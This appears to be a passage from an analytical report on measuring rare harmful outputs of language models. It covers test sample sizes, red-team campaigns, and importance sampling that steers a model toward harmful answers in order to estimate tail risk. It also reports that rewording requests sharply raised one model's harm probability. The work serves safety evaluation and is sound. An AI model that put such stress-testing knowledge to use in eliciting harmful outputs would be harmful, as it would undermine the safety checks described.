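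A test of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to find no harmful responses if the harm rate is 0.1 per cent as it is if the rate is 0.05 per cent. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44 per cent after seeing that result. If the two rates were 1 and 0.5 per cent, the same result would lower the probability of the higher rate to 7 per cent.

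The table gives the number of clean tests that Kaur calculates for several claims. The last column converts the second column into tokens, at 100,000 tokens per test.

| Claim | Tests for a 1% rate | Tests for a 0.1% rate | Tokens for a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 14 million |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 30 million |
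| The odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46 million |
| The odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92 million |

The sample sizes are correct, but Kaur is too generous in saying that existing benchmarks support every claim in the table at a rate of 1 per cent. Of the five suites whose sizes the analysis gives, only SafetyBench has the 915 items needed for the last row, and its 2,100 items are multiple-choice questions. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, supports the first three claims. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, with 400 and 313, support the first two.

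Kaur doesn't consider how input length changes the number of tests that can be run. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as an upper limit and calculates that a clean result could then halve the odds for harm rates down to about 0.0014 per cent. If each test has 1,000 tokens, the same total number of tokens allows only 1,000 tests of 100,000 tokens, and the lowest such rate rises to 0.14 per cent.

When a developer runs few long tests, finding a failure can be more informative than finding none. By Kaur's formula, one failure in ten tests gives more evidence than no failures if the harm rate is below about 7 per cent.

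Skilled attacks can also provide more evidence per test. Suppose, hypothetically, that a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts do when the harm rate is 0.1 per cent. To measure the actual success rates for long inputs, a developer would need models known to misbehave on such inputs and others known to be acceptable.

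### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

A model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply, because it chooses its tokens partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 10,000 sampled answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

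To estimate such probabilities more cheaply, the researchers use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, and sample from this unsafe version. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = average of (probability under the original / probability under the unsafe version), counting harmless answers as zero

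Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version once in ten. If every harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely from the original model than from the unsafe version, each one counts as 1/1,000. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is about 5 per cent. In the experiments, the method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach matching estimates.

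Angell and colleagues tried the method only on single-turn questions and on models that don't reason before answering. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. It also estimates the risk for one exact input. When another model reworded the requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Adding 100,000 tokens changes an input much more than rewording a request does.

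The researchers also used estimates from 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70 per cent. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so both groups came from the same population. Predicting the risk of long inputs from short ones would still require an assumption that links the two.

Angell and colleagues only outline an extension to conversations, which multiplies the probability ratios from all the turns. These products can vary enormously, so a few samples can dominate the estimate. If the reweighting at each turn kept 80 per cent of the effective sample, and the turns were independent, about 1 per cent would remain after 20 turns. Five hundred conversations would then give an effective sample of about six.

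The method looks more practical for a short answer to a fixed long document. The formula stays the same because only the answer needs reweighting, and the developer can process the document once for all 500 samples. Nobody has shown that the altered model still produces the right kinds of harmful answer after 100,000 tokens, so a developer would first have to compare the estimates with ordinary sampling on requests where failures are common. If the two agreed, the developer could estimate the failure probability of the same request at several lengths, even where ordinary tests would find no failures, and check whether that probability rises smoothly with length.
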